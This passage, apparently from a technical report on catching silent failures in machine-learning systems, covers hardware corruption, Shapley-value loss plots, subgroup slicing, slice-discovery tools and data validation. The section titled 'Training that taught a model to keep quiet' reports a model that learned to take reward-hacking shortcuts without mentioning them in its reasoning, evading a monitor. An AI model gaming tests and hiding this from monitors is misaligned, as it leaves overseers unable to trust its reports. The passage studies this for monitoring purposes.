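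TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 reproduced real silent errors within one training iteration, meaning a single round of changes to the model. With only 20 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 99%. The tool may also do worse on errors that nobody has noticed yet, since somebody had already found and diagnosed these 20. It did find six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries, which is better evidence of how well it detects unnoticed errors.

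Hardware can also cause errors, as when a slightly defective chip occasionally returns a wrong result without reporting it. Engineers call this silent data corruption. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model, and attributes six of them to silent data corruption. The six cases include only corruption that interrupted the run and that someone identified.

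*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared the same training on healthy machines and on machines that a cloud provider had removed from service because of silent data corruption. The effect varied a lot between defective machines. Most of the errors in individual calculations were small, but they could lead training to different weights, and in some cases the loss jumped. The study shows that corruption can change a model without an obvious signal in the loss, but not that such models usually give worse answers, because different weights aren't necessarily worse.

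### Training that taught a model to keep quiet

Training can also improve the metric a team tracks while the model's behaviour gets worse. Language models sometimes get a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some openly discuss such shortcuts there, so a monitor may notice them.

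For its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google analysed a small training run it had already carried out, in which the text of the model's reasoning affected how training changed the model. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, the use of words related to hacking fell by 61%, but features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

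If a 26% rise in those features means 26% more shortcuts, the number of silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). This estimate is rough because the features are signs of hacking, not a count of it. A team that monitored only the model's words would have thought the model was improving.

In a similar run where Google hid the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning it in the first run. Dilution wasn't the cause, because the shortcuts weren't rare. A different average, the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them, revealed the problem. The first run was small and not part of any model that Google released, so it shows that training on written reasoning can have this effect, but not how large the effect would be in a full-sized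 model.

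## What does dividing the loss among input features reveal?

A fault in one input usually leaves the others intact, so a team can look for it by measuring how much each feature raises or lowers the loss. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues do this with Shapley values in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, the journal version of *Explainable AI for Trees*. They divide the loss of a single prediction among the features, whereas Zhang and colleagues used Shapley values to divide a rise in loss among changes in the data.

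### Shapley values for one prediction

The calculation starts with the expected loss when the model has only some of a case's features. The software takes those features from the case and the rest from a background case, such as an operation in the training data. It runs the model on this mixture and compares the prediction with the case's true outcome to get a loss. Averaging these losses over many background cases gives the expected loss.

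Suppose a model has two features, and a fault then corrupts the first one:

| | Before the fault | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, no features known | 10 | 10 |
| Only the first known | 6 | 13 |
| Only the second known | 9 | 9 |
| Both known | 4 | 12 |
| Contribution of the first | −4.5 | +3 |
| Contribution of the second | −1.5 | −1 |

Before the fault, the first feature lowers the loss by 4 if the model receives it first (from 10 to 6) and by 5 if the model receives it second (from 9 to 4). Its contribution is the average change in loss, −4.5. The second feature lowers the loss by 1 or 2, so its contribution is −1.5. The two contributions add up to −6, the full change in loss from 10 to 4. With more features, the average covers every possible order, as in Zhang and colleagues' formula.

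After the fault, the first feature raises the loss by 3 in either order, so its contribution has changed sign and the prediction would be better without it. The second feature's contribution also changes, from −1.5 to −1, though nothing is wrong with that feature. How much it helps depends on the first feature, so a fault in one input can slightly change the plots of others.

Lundberg and colleagues use Shapley values because no other method in a large class has all three of the following properties. The contributions add up to the full result. A feature that makes no difference gets a contribution of zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds more regardless of the other features, its contribution doesn't fall. For monitoring, the first property means that the average contributions account exactly for the average loss.

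If the fault affects 1% of cases, the average loss rises by 0.08, from 4 to 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 12 = 4.08. The average contribution of the first feature rises by 0.075, from −4.5 to −4.425. So averaging still dilutes the fault when the loss is divided among features. Dividing the loss helps only if a feature's contributions are less noisy than the loss, or if the team looks at individual cases instead of the average.

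### Three problems in the hospital data

Lundberg and colleagues tested the idea on the 147,000 hospital procedures, each with 2,185 features. They trained a tree-based model on the first year of data and used the next three years to simulate deployment. The model explained about 67% of the variation in durations, compared with 63% for a neural network and 60% for a linear model.

They then compared the overall loss chart with plots for single features, where each dot is one procedure. A dot's height is the feature's contribution to that procedure's loss, and its colour shows the feature's value.

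The first problem was the planted swap of operating rooms 6 and 13. The overall chart did not show it, but the plot for the feature "in room 6" changed clearly when the swap began.

The researchers hadn't known about the other two faults. One appeared shortly after the simulated deployment began, when the contribution of general anesthesia to the loss rose sharply and then returned to normal. This happened because a temporary configuration problem in the electronic records had corrupted the data for some procedures.

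The third was gradual. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that doctors can treat with ablation, which destroys the small areas of heart tissue responsible. During training and early deployment, the feature recording whether a patient had atrial fibrillation lowered the loss. It slowly became less useful and eventually made predictions worse, because new technology and staffing changes had altered how long ablations took. This was drift, and the pipeline had worked correctly throughout.

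### Why the room plot showed the swap

An example with some invented numbers shows where the extra sensitivity comes from. Suppose operations in room 6 take 40 minutes longer than the model would predict without the room as an input, those in room 13 take 40 minutes less, and the model has learned both differences. Each room has 1% of the operations, and the root mean squared error is 61 minutes, as in the Pennsylvania study. The room is added after all the other features, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

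For a correctly labelled operation in room 6, knowing the room removes a 40-minute bias, which lowers the expected squared error by 40² = 1,600. After the swap, an operation labelled "room 6" took place in room 13. The prediction would be 40 minutes too long on average without the label, but is 80 minutes too long with it. The label's contribution to the expected squared error therefore changes from −1,600 to 80² − 40² = +4,800.

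The swap adds 6,400 to the squared error of 2% of operations, so the overall average rises by 128. If the errors are normally distributed, the earlier sample-size formula gives about 26,500 operations in each window for an 80% chance of detecting this rise. The average contribution of "in room 6" changes by only 64, but detecting that change takes about 1,000 operations per window. The contribution is close to zero for the 99% of operations with a different label, so they add almost no noise.

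Those 1,000 operations include about ten in room 6. A team that watched only the loss in room 6 would also need about ten. Most of the gain therefore comes from separating room 6's operations from the rest, which an ordinary chart for that room would also do. But the feature plots do this for every feature, so nobody has to guess in advance that room 6 matters.

Simple statistics of the inputs would not reveal this swap, because 1% of operations are labelled "room 6" and 1% "room 13" both before and after it, and every label is present and valid. If room 6 had handled 3% of operations and room 13 only 1%, the share labelled "room 6" would have dropped from 3% to 1%, and a basic check would have caught the swap. With equal shares, the team would have to check combinations of features, such as which surgeons work in which room, and 2,185 features form about 2.4 million pairs.

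A simple check of the inputs might have revealed the anesthesia problem, for instance if the corruption changed the share of procedures recorded as using general anesthesia. Checking the inputs would not have been enough for the ablations, because the procedure was the same and its duration changed.

### How far the experiment goes

The hospital experiment shows that feature plots can reveal problems that the overall chart hides. It provides much less evidence about how well they would work as an alarm, because the researchers planted only one fault and knew which of the 2,185 plots to look at. Finding two real problems that nobody had noticed is stronger evidence, but Lundberg and colleagues don't report how many other plots seemed to change for no reason.

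If software applied the three-sigma rule to all 2,185 features, it would raise about six false alarms at every check. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, and some signals would still easily pass it. The drift in atrial fibrillation, for example, had a *p*-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is still about 10⁻¹⁵ after multiplying by the number of features. But a tiny *p*-value shows only that a trend is unlikely to be chance. Many aspects of a hospital's work will change a little over three years, and someone still has to decide which changes matter.

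The simulation also used old records, so the researchers had every outcome from the start. A team monitoring a live model can't calculate a case's contributions to the loss until it knows the outcome, so the delays and gaps described earlier apply. Privacy rules prevent the release of the hospital data, so other researchers can't count the false alarms for themselves.

Even a correct alarm identifies only a feature. The team learns from it which room to ask about, but not whether the labels were swapped or the rooms were really exchanged.

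### Background cases and correlated features

A feature's contribution also depends on the analyst's choices, such as which background cases supply values for the missing features. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, illustrate this with a mortality model's prediction for a 74-year-old man. Compared with the general population, his age and sex strongly affect the prediction. Compared with other older men, his sex has no effect, his age matters less and his physical activity matters much more. Both results are correct for the group used as the comparison.

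A monitoring team should therefore keep the background cases fixed, or at least record when they change. In the two-feature example, suppose new background cases raised the expected loss from 10 to 11 when no features are known. The contributions would then add up to −7 instead of −6, and at least one plot would move even though every prediction had stayed the same. If background cases are collected during a fault and most have the same wrong value for a feature, a new case with that value looks normal.

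Chen and colleagues also show that replacing the many background cases with one average case is wrong in general. Suppose an operation took 150 minutes, and the model predicts 110 for one background case and 190 for another. The two squared errors average 1,600, but the average prediction is 150, which has an error of zero.

When features are correlated, the credit each one gets depends on how missing features are filled in. Suppose two columns always contain the same value, but the model reads only the first. One approach fills in missing features with values that are likely given the known ones. Knowing the second column then reveals the first, so the two share the credit equally. The other approach, called interventional, takes missing values from the background cases regardless of the known ones, so the second column gets zero credit.

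The interventional version suits a search for faults, because a fault in a column that the model doesn't use can't harm its predictions. Lundberg and colleagues adopted this version in their journal paper, and credit other researchers with justifying it better than they originally had. However, it creates impossible cases, such as a newborn with 30 years of medical history. The model saw nothing like them in training, so the average includes predictions that may be meaningless. Chen and colleagues suggest that choosing background cases from a similar group of people might reduce the problem.

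### Computing cost and other kinds of model

Exact Shapley values would normally take too long to compute, because the number of possible sets of features doubles with each feature added. With 2,185 features, that number has 658 digits. Lundberg and colleagues developed TreeExplainer, which uses the structure of decision trees to avoid checking every set, and its computing time grows only moderately with the size of the model. They estimate that methods based on random sampling would need years of computing to match its precision on even the smallest of their three datasets.

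TreeExplainer works only for tree-based models. Chen and colleagues' method, DeepSHAP, also covers neural networks, linear models and chains in which one model's output is another's input. It works backwards from the final result, dividing each model's share among its inputs in proportion to their effects. Suppose a bank's model uses a fraud score from another company. For one applicant, the score is 20 points higher than in the background case, which adds 0.4 to the loss. If one of the fraud model's inputs accounts for 15 of the 20 points, that input gets 15/20 of the 0.4, or 0.3.

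The loss is one more step at the end of the chain. In tests on a model predicting deaths, DeepSHAP divided the loss about a hundred times faster than methods that treat the model as a black box.

To see whether this would reveal a fault, Chen and colleagues trained that model on US health surveys from 1999 to 2008 and tested it on surveys from 2009 to 2014. They then changed body weight from kilograms to pounds in the last four years of data, so a recorded weight of 70 became 154. Among people who died, body weight's contributions to the loss clearly revealed the error.

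The wrong weight values lowered the loss among people who survived. The model treated a higher weight as protective, so the wrong values made it more confident that people would live, which was correct for survivors. Suppose the error halves the predicted risk of death from 10% to 5% for a group in which 10% die. With the logarithmic loss, the deaths raise the average loss by 0.069 and the survivors lower it by 0.049. About 70% of the increase cancels out, both in the feature's average contribution and in the overall loss. A team can avoid this by plotting the feature's contribution separately for people who died and people who survived.

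They also found a problem they hadn't planted. Blood lead raised the loss much more in the later surveys than in the training data. Hiding the blood lead values of the ten worst-affected people in each period changed the loss more in the later period, which supports the finding.

As Sculley and colleagues warned, a model often depends on scores from another team or company. A plot for "fraud score" could show that the score had begun to do harm, but not which of its inputs was at fault. With DeepSHAP, a bank can send the score's contribution back to the fraud company, which divides it among the score's inputs without revealing its model. Chen and colleagues tried this with simulated fraud, credit and bank models built from home-loan data. The results were about as good as those of black-box methods that had access to all three models. The researchers explained the bank model's predictions,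 and the test included no fault, so it doesn't show how well companies could trace a fault this way.

Unlike TreeExplainer, DeepSHAP gives approximate values and doesn't guarantee all the desirable properties of Shapley values. Chen and colleagues consider it better suited to debugging than to explaining high-stakes decisions.

### Can people use the plots?

Shapley values are easy to misread. A positive value means that the feature's present value raises the model's output compared with the background cases. In a published criticism, Kumar and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean increasing the feature would increase the output. For example, if a model predicts the lowest risk at a middling blood pressure, a very low pressure raises the predicted risk, but increasing the pressure would lower it.

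In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tested whether people make this mistake. They asked online workers whether a model's output would rise if a certain feature increased. There were four groups of 20 people, and each person practised on 15 questions before answering 15 more. People shown Shapley values got 41.4% right, which was no better than guessing or than the group shown no explanation, who got 48.6%. People shown results from LIME, which fits a simple model around each case, got 69.4%.

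The same study gave a much better result for finding a data fault. The researchers trained models on census data and, in some of them, replaced the age of 10% of high earners with the average age, 38. This imitates a pipeline that fills in missing values. New groups of workers had to say which models had the fault:

| What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Shapley values | 67.4% |
| A model that is a sum of separate feature effects | 64.4% |
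| LIME | 48.0% |
| Predictions only | 40.7% |

The criticism is right about one use of Shapley values but doesn't rule out another. To find a fault, a team needs to know which feature is behaving unusually, not what would happen if its value increased. Still, people missed a lot. A program trained on the same Shapley values was right every time with 1,000 cases at a time, 84% of the time with ten, and 63% with one. This suggests software should read the plots first and pass the unusual ones to a person. The workers weren't data scientists, and the plots explained predictions instead of losses, so engineers with loss plots might do better or worse.

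### Attributions without outcomes

Predictions, unlike the loss, can be explained without outcomes. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) compare how input features contribute to a model's predictions on older and new data. They train a second model, the detector, to tell from these contributions whether a case is old or new. If the detector does no better than chance, with an AUC near 0.5, the features are affecting the model's predictions as before. If it does better, the features it relies on indicate what has changed.

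Testing each input's contribution to the loss, instead of the input itself, can avoid some false alarms. If an input shifts but the model ignores it, a test of the inputs raises an alarm, while the contributions stay the same. Testing contributions can also detect changes that tests of single inputs miss. In a simulation with 50,000 cases before and after the change, two independent inputs became slightly correlated, at 0.2. Tests on each input detected no change, with *p*-values of 0.33 and 0.60. The same tests on the contributions gave *p*-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

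*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compared the method with several others. One test gradually increased the correlation between two inputs. Another used census data on income and gradually added people from an ethnic group missing from the training data. The table shows how closely each method's score followed the size of the change, where 1 is perfect.

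| What the method compares | Growing correlation | New group |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, with a detector | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, by the distance between old and new | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, with a detector | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Inputs, with a detector | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Inputs, one at a time | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The method did well in both tests, but a simple comparison of the predictions did almost as well. The low score of 0.18 probably reflects the choice of a linear detector, which can't detect a new correlation between inputs whose averages stay the same. The table also doesn't show how often each method would raise a false alarm. The main practical advantage of the contributions is that they help identify the feature responsible.

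Mougan and colleagues also trained a model on 2014 census data from California to predict whether people's commutes took more than 20 minutes, then applied it to 2018 data from across the United States. The detector found the smallest change in California and the largest in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status was the most important feature. These results are plausible. They show that the model used its inputs differently in Puerto Rico, but not that its predictions there were worse.

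Looking at one feature's contributions at a time can miss a change that affects all the predictions. Mougan Navarro makes this criticism of Lundberg's earlier method for finding the causes of unfair predictions. For example, suppose a model subtracts one input from another, and each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The two inputs are always equal in one group of people and always different in the other. Each input's contributions have the same distribution in both groups, yet the model outputs 0 for everyone in the first group and either 1 or -1 for everyone in the second.

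Mougan Navarro addresses this by giving the detector all of a case's contributions together. But the linear detector used in the main experiments would still fail on this example, because the groups differ only in how the two contributions combine. A tree-based detector could learn the difference.

Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that no method of this kind can detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes when the inputs stay the same. In the hospital data, such a method might have detected the anesthesia problem if the corruption changed the values the model received. It would have missed ablations becoming longer or shorter, since the model received the same inputs and made the same predictions as before.

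Whether the team sees the swapped rooms in the plots depends on how the model learned to use the room number. If the model adds a fixed number of minutes for each room, the label "room 6" contributes the same amount to the predictions, equally often, after the swap, so its plot doesn't change. If the effect of the room depends on the type of operation, the contributions may shift, because the label now comes with a different mix of operations.

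## Does watching subgroups find what the average hides?

A team that has outcomes can also reduce dilution by averaging the loss within each of several chosen slices, such as operating rooms, countries or app versions, and raising an alarm when any of these averages rises. This works very well when a fault affects most of the cases in one slice, but it can work worse than watching the overall average when the fault and the slices only partly overlap.

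### The price of looking in many places

The earlier service makes 10,000 predictions a day, and a fault raises the loss by 0.3 on 0.5% of them. If the team knew which cases to watch, it would need 63 of them in each window, which would take about a day and a quarter to collect. If it didn't know, it might watch 2,000 slices, one of which is exactly the affected group. Testing each slice at the 5% level would then produce about 100 false alarms even when the system is healthy.

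The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. Each slice gets a level of 0.05/2,000, or 0.000025, and the threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to about 4.2. The sample-size formula then gives

$$n = \frac{2\,(4.215+0.84)^2 \times 0.6^2}{0.3^2} \approx 205$$

The service handles 50 affected cases a day, so the window fills in about 4 days, compared with 251 for the overall average. Adding more slices costs surprisingly little, because the tails of a normal distribution thin out so fast:

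| Slices watched | Threshold, in standard errors | Affected cases per window | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 63 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 120 | 2.4 |
| 2,000 | 4.2 | 205 | 4.1 |
| 200,000 | 5.2 | 288 | 5.8 |

These figures are for a single comparison. If the team repeats all 2,000 tests every day for a month, it runs 60,000 tests and needs about 266 cases, or 5.3 days. It could also keep a running chart for each slice. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) does this with CUSUM charts of sensitivity for different patient groups, and reports few false alarms and short detection delays.

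Calendar effects also matter less in a small slice. A day effect of 0.01 raised the wait for the overall average from 251 days to 948. In a slice with 50 cases a day, the scatter of individual losses is so much larger that the same effect adds only about 1% to the wait. Losses are often skewed, though, and the normal approximation is least reliable this far out in the tails, so a real threshold may have to be higher.

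### When the fault and the slice don't match

If a fault affects only a fraction *f* of the cases in a slice, averaging over the slice still dilutes it. The slice's average loss rises by *f*Δ instead of Δ, so the team needs 205/*f*² cases from that slice.

| Where the fault falls | Cases needed from the slice | Days |
|---|---|---|
| On exactly one slice, with 0.5% of all cases | 205 | 4 |
| On a tenth of one slice, with 5% of all cases | 20,500 | 41 |
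| Evenly across ten slices, each with 0.5% of all cases | 20,500 | 410 |
| On exactly one slice, with 0.01% of all cases | 205 | 205 |

In each of the first three rows, the fault affects the same number of people, and the overall average would reveal it in 251 days. So watching slices is slower than watching the average if the fault is spread across them. If all the affected cases are in one slice, the wait grows in proportion to the size of that slice, and watching slices is faster only if that slice has less than about 31% of the traffic.

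The fault in the last row affects one person a day. Watching the subgroup would reveal it in 205 days, compared with about 1,700 years for the overall average, but that is still a long time for the people affected.

A team can try to match more faults by slicing on combinations of attributes. With 20 attributes of ten values each, there are 200 single-value slices, 19,000 pairs and 1.14 million triples. Correcting for all of these tests raises the number of cases needed per slice only to about 320. The main drawback of fine slicing is that each slice has so few cases. A typical triple covers a thousandth of the traffic, or ten cases a day, so collecting 320 takes a month.

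### A test with 192,099 slices

Giobergia and de Alfaro (2024), in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, tested this on census records of 48,842 people, using a model that predicts income. Their program, DriftInspector, listed all 192,099 combinations of attribute values that covered at least 1% of the training data, each defining a subgroup that could overlap with others. It compared the model's accuracy on each subgroup in a recent window of about 4,000 people with its accuracy in an earlier window. It raised an alarm if the accuracy on any subgroup differed by more than five standard errors, which is close to the Bonferroni threshold for that many tests.

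To create each change, the researchers picked a slice at random and gradually reversed the correct labels for some of its members. DriftInspector missed 14.6% of these changes and raised a false alarm in 1.6% of trials without a change. Six of the seven methods that watched overall performance missed between 25% and 46% of the changes. When the slice contained at least 10% of the population, all the methods that the researchers compared by slice size performed nearly perfectly.

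The test favoured slicing, because a combination of recorded attributes defined every fault. Even so, small slices could reveal only large drops in accuracy. A slice with 1% of the population had only about 41 people in each window, so its accuracy would have had to fall from, say, 85% to about 39% to trigger an alarm.

### Searching for slices in tables

Before a team can watch a slice, someone has to define it. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe Slice Finder, a program that searches for groups on which a model does badly. It takes a table of cases with their features, their true outcomes and the model's loss on each. After sorting numbers into ranges, it tests every single feature value, such as "education = master's", by comparing the losses inside the slice with those outside it. A slice qualifies if the difference is statistically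 significant and also large compared with the usual scatter. The measure of size is

$$\phi = \frac{\bar{\ell}_{\text{inside}}-\bar{\ell}_{\text{outside}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma^2_{\text{inside}}+\sigma^2_{\text{outside}})/2}}$$

and the main experiments required at least 0.4. If a slice doesn't qualify, the program adds a second feature and tests the narrower slices, then a third. It returns a short list, with the simplest descriptions and the largest slices first.

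The fault in the running example has φ = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 in its own slice, so it would qualify. If it affected only half of the slice, φ would be about 0.25, and the program would then look for another feature that separates the affected half.

The program can't easily use a Bonferroni correction, because the number of slices it will test isn't fixed in advance. Instead, it uses α-investing, which starts with a budget for false discoveries, uses some of it on each test and adds to it whenever a slice proves significant. This limits the expected number of false discoveries to a chosen fraction of the expected total number of discoveries.

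To test the search, the researchers chose random slices and reversed the labels of about half the cases in each. They measured what share of the cases it flagged were in those slices, and what share of the cases in those slices it flagged. The full search consistently beat a faster version based on a decision tree, which can't find overlapping slices, and both beat ordinary clustering.

They also ran the program on a random 1/128 of their 30,000 census records, or about 230 people. The slices it found matched those from the full data with a score of 0.88 out of 1. The score is based on the number of people in the slices, so it can be high even if the sample misses small ones. The largest slice, married people, had 14,065 people. Another slice found in the full data had only 94 people, who all had one particular capital gain, and the sample would contain fewer than one of them on average.

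Slice Finder reports where a model does worse than elsewhere, but the model doesn't necessarily have a fault there. It may do worse on married people, for example, only because their incomes are harder to predict. For a newly trained model, Chung and colleagues suggest searching the difference between its loss and the old model's loss on each case. This would suit the earlier example, where a retrained model misreads a feature for one country but its gains elsewhere cancel the damage in the average.

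### Searching for slices in images

An X-ray has no column recording whether the patient has a chest drain. For such data, *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a second model that converts both images and phrases into lists of numbers called embeddings. An image and a phrase with similar meanings get similar embeddings.

Domino groups labelled images into clusters that look alike, have the same true label and get the same prediction from the tested model. One cluster might therefore consist mostly of missed cases. Domino then compares each cluster's average embedding with thousands of phrases and returns the closest phrase as a description.

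The researchers built 1,235 tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each, they created a known weak slice by making a group rare in the training data, making the label correlate with something irrelevant in that data, or mislabeling one group. Some tests used trained models and others used simulated predictions. Domino identified 36% of the weak slices, while earlier methods identified at most 23%. On the photographs, the phrase Domino ranked first described the slice correctly in 35% to 41% of tests, depending on the type of weakness.

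So Domino missed almost two-thirds of the slices, although the researchers had made sure each test contained one. The standard score is also lenient. It counts only how many of the ten most typical images in a cluster belong to the true slice, so a method can score well and still miss most of the affected cases. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give people a false sense of security.

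### Language models that suggest explanations

Newer methods ask a language model why a system might be failing, then check its suggestions against the data. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) starts with an image classifier and a collection of captions or radiology reports. It finds the sentences that best describe what correctly classified images have and misclassified ones lack. A language model reads 100 or 200 of these sentences and proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on. For each attribute, *LADDER* then picks out the images that lack it and reports them as a slice if their error rate is at least 10 percentage points above the rate for their class.

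For collapsed lungs, the retrieved sentences repeatedly mentioned chest tubes, so the program found the same weakness a radiologist had once found by hand. It can also read the technical data stored with medical images, such as how a file encodes brightness. This helps find pipeline faults, which may show up in that data but not in the picture. Across three medical datasets, the researchers report scores about 50% better than those of Domino and another clustering method.

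Later results were more mixed. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on standard image tests with known weak slices. LADDER scored 0.86 and 0.85 on two of the tests, where Domino scored 1.00 and 0.90, but LADDER did better than Domino on a third test with more complicated slices.

GH-ESD looks for errors in object detection, such as a bicycle that the system misses because a person is partly in front of it. A language model describes likely difficulties, and a model that reads images scores how well each object fits each description. The program keeps a description if errors are more common among objects that fit it better. To test the program, three specialists defined 21 kinds of detection failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching real errors to these and to a similar set for another task.

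| Method | Slices reported | Share that matched a true failure | Share of true failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 102 | 74% | 90% |
| HiBug2, which tries combinations of tags | 3,666 | 36% | 71% |

The 90% figure is probably too optimistic for live use. The researchers replaced every error outside the defined slices with the right answer, which made the slices easier to find. The language model that judged whether a description matched a true failure had also helped write GH-ESD's descriptions. *HiBug2* (2025) acknowledges that its tags are sometimes wrong but argues that a few wrong tags hardly change a slice's average. The formula above supports this. If 10% of a slice's members don't belong there, *f* is 0.9, and the team needs about 253 cases instead of 205.

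Similar methods now exist for language models. *ProbeLLM* (2026) groups wrong answers by how the model failed as well as by topic, and has a language model describe each group. *ProbeAgent* (2026) accepts a description only if it fits every failure in the group and none of the most similar failures outside it. It then tests the accepted descriptions on failures it had set aside.

### Are the discovered slices real?

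If a program searches thousands of groups, some will have high error rates by chance. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) looked for patterns in the errors of a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The model was wrong on 51% of 115 questions about long documents. An existing search program found a group of questions, defined by three properties, on which the error rate was 93%.

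Repantis and colleagues then tested 41 simple properties more carefully. They shuffled each property's labels among the questions to see how large a difference in error rates chance could produce. They had set aside other questions to recheck any property that passed this first test, but none did. In a separate analysis with a looser first test, one property passed with a difference of 36 percentage points, which shrank to 5 on the new questions.

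This doesn't prove that the model's errors had no pattern. With so few questions, the method had an 80% chance of confirming a real pattern only if the error rates differed by 46 or 47 percentage points. The researchers also tested a standard correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, on shuffled errors from the same questions. It confirmed a false pattern 1.4% of the time, compared with 8.5% for their own method.

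Splitting the data can avoid most of the correction needed for running many tests. Singh and colleagues use one half to find the most suspicious subgroup and the other half to test only that one. In the running example, the second half would need just 63 affected cases per window, assuming the first half had led to the right subgroup, which is a big assumption. In simulations with 8,000 cases before a change and 8,000 after it, their method detected one kind of harmful change in a subgroup 94% of the time and another 56%.

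### What no slice shows

Searching recorded attributes can't find a group that none of them marks, such as the untreated patients in the hidden stratification study. *BehaviorBox* (2025) makes the same point about early slice-finding methods, which worked only if someone had recorded the right category. Embeddings help only if they capture the relevant difference. People can also label some of the errors by hand. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, tested software that chooses which errors a person should look at next. For several slices of a model's errors in recognising toxic comments, the software achieved competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels. But the person still has to recognise what the errors have in common.

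Measuring a slice's loss also requires outcomes for its cases. If only a tenth of the affected cases ever get an outcome, the 4-day wait becomes 41 days, and if none do, the slice has no loss to plot. The fault itself may remove the outcomes, for example by breaking the match between predictions and results for one country. A team should therefore also count the outcomes in each slice, since a sudden fall is itself a warning sign.

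Slicing works worst on faults that strike at random. If a fault corrupts a random 0.5% of all requests, about 0.5% of every slice is bad. Detecting the fault in a slice with a tenth of the traffic would take about 8,200 days, compared with 251 for the overall average. But a fault that looks random to users may not be random inside the system. Anthropic's routing error affected a small share of ordinary requests, all of which went to the wrong group of servers. Slicing quality scores by server could have separated those requests, while slicing by topic or language might not have. It is therefore worth recording how the system handled each request, including the server and software version, as well as who sent it.

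### More alarms than anyone can read

Watching 2,000 slices could produce more alarms than staff can handle. The Bonferroni correction limits false alarms caused by chance to at most about one round of testing in twenty. Real but harmless changes are a bigger problem. A school holiday may change the loss in one region, and a new product may be hard to predict for a month. Because these changes are real, no statistical correction will remove the alarms they trigger.

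A single fault can also set off many alarms. In one example, Giobergia and de Alfaro blurred photographs of young people who shared three other attributes. That slice ranked 17th on the program's list, and many of those above it were narrower versions of the same group. An engineer who read the top few would have had a good idea of the problem, but one who received each as a separate alert would have had to sort through many alerts about the same fault.

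However, overlap can be useful. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the results from strongest to weakest and sets a looser threshold for each further result, so several moderately strong signals can pass together. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) adapts this to continuous monitoring, so that evidence from several slices lowers the threshold for the rest. Such methods limit the share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. But according to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), keeping that share low over an unlimited period can mean raising the threshold over time, so the method may be slow to detect a late fault.

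Staff can rank the alarms and start at the top, but the order depends on what the team values. Suppose that over four days, loss rises by 0.05 on a slice with 20% of the traffic and by 0.3 on a slice with 0.5%. The first rise is about 5.3 standard errors and the second is 5, so ranking by statistical strength puts the large slice first. Ranking by total harm does too, because the large slice adds 100 units of loss a day and the small one adds 15. Only ranking by harm per person puts the small slice first, but it also favours tiny slices with noisy averages.

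When each test is expensive, testers can also use a ranking to choose what to test. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that repair software. After a change to the system, it runs a few tasks from each slice and checks for changes in how the model works, such as switching back and forth between editing and testing. It then ranks the slices by how likely they are to have got worse. This found damaged slices sooner than checking them in random order, though random order is a weak baseline.

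Large computing systems already filter their alerts. *AlertGuardian* (2026) reports cutting one cloud system's alerts from 300,000 a day to about 15,000, or ten a minute. Software then groups the important ones and decides whether to call an engineer. These alerts were about computers, not slices of a model's predictions, and the filter made some errors in recognising critical alerts, with an F1 score of 0.92.

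Without such help, people filter alerts themselves. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* reports that engineers who got too many false alerts silenced some, which could make them miss real drops in performance. Tools that evaluate alerts based on engineers' past responses, like the one at the advertising company described earlier, have a similar weakness. If engineers had always dismissed alarms about a small slice, such a tool could hide the next one, even if it was real. According to *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, experienced engineers preferred to see the alerts and filter them themselves.

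## Which faults can be caught by checking data and code instead of loss?

Many faults change a model's inputs before they affect the team's measurements of its predictions. Software can check those inputs as they arrive, without waiting for outcomes. These checks miss errors that leave the data looking normal, and they often flag harmless changes.

### Writing down what the data should look like

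*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argues that errors in input data can cancel out any benefit from faster or more accurate training, and that companies should treat data as an important asset in its own right. Google's method relies on a schema, a list of rules for each feature. Software infers a first version from the training data. For the hospital model, the schema might require the room to be one of 40 known labels, past durations to be positive numbers, and every record to include the patient's age.

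An engineer then corrects the rules. *The ML Test Score*, another Google paper, by Breck, Cai and colleagues, suggests that engineers might write down their expectations before looking at the data, so that the data doesn't influence those expectations. Otherwise, an error already in the data can become a rule.

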